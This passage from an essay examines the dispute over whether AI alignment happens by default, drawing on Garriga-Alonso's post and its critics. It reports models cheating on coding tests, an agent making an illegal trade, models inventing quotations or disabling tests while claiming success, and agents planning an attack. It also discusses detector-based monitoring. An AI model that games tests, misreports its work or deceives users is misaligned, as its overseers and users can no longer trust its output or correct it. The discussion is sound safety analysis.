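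Internal measurements might catch some of what these tests miss. Wang and colleagues suggest using features such as the toxic persona as an early warning, because that feature had become more active in a model that cheated on programming problems but passed their main misalignment test. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes something similar, and calls it even more modest than retargeting the search. A detector would flag text in which the model is acting as a villain, and the system would discard it unless the user had asked for something like a superhero story. Such a detector only works for traits that researchers have thought to look for, so it could miss an agent that sincerely wants to please the scorer, which might never sound like a villain.

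### The dispute over current models

In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that alignment was largely happening by default. He saw each new generation of models following developers' intentions better, contrary to classic arguments that stronger optimization for flawed rewards would produce AIs with goals people don't share. In his view, models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and later training quickly pushes them towards the good. Developers can then use each aligned model to help align the next.

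Much of Garriga-Alonso's evidence concerns how well models respond to being told what people want. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after its managers put it under pressure. Garriga-Alonso thought the managers had hinted that they wanted the trade. He pointed out that clear instructions to behave this way raised the rate to nearly 100%, while clear instructions not to lowered it to nearly 0%. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave rewarded a model for passing an internal lie detector. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working throughout training.

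The programming tests of Opus 4.5 are a counterexample, since the model still cheated at a rate of 35% despite clear instructions. The difference may be that developers train models intensively on programming tasks with automatic tests, but train few models to trade shares by rewarding profits. If so, instructions work best where training hasn't rewarded a conflicting proxy. The experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

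Some readers of Garriga-Alonso's post said his description of models didn't match their experience. One wrote that models lied to them every day, by inventing quotations or by switching off tests and then claiming to have solved the problem. This reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and it had made up several that looked exactly like what the reader wanted. Another reader thought "lying" was the wrong word, because a model that makes up the contents of a document will make up something relevant. Both explanations predict the same quotations, so choosing between them would require knowing whether the model represented the quotations as false when it wrote them.

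Garriga-Alonso tried the same document and got a short, accurate quotation. When he asked for a longer one, the model replied that it couldn't read the file, so he concluded that it had produced the first from memory. He counted this as slight evidence against his view. Someone else offered to report the problem so that developers could investigate, but the first reader suspected that patching one example would only hide a general tendency. This is a small example of Wentworth's worry about iteration. Chen and colleagues' results partly address it, since they show that fixes do generalize if developers test for the failure in several different ways.

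The attack on Hugging Face came several months later, and it counts against some of the post's claims more than others. Garriga-Alonso had written that reward hacking was rarer than he expected and that each release seemed to reduce it. The July agents don't seem to fit that trend. But he also argued that models' written reasoning is mostly honest and would reveal a plot. The agents did write down their plans, although OpenAI found out only after the attack.

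Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. The article argues instead that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that many more will soon arise.

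Part of the disagreement is about what "by default" covers. Wentworth's 10% estimate was for systems that end up pursuing human values. Garriga-Alonso's claim is about models following developers' intentions, and he expects developers to keep working toward that with monitoring, honesty training and help from earlier models. He could be right even if no model has human values as its goal. Dalrymple's estimate is about extinction, which might be unlikely for reasons unrelated to what models value.

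Others use "alignment by default" even more loosely. *Senses of alignment by default* distinguishes several meanings, including one in which market incentives, employees' ordinary safety concerns, social norms and the usual government responses are together enough to contain the risks. In that sense, a company that withdraws a dishonest model because its customers complain is an example of alignment by default. This doesn't ensure that the next model will be honest, since it might only be better at avoiding complaints.
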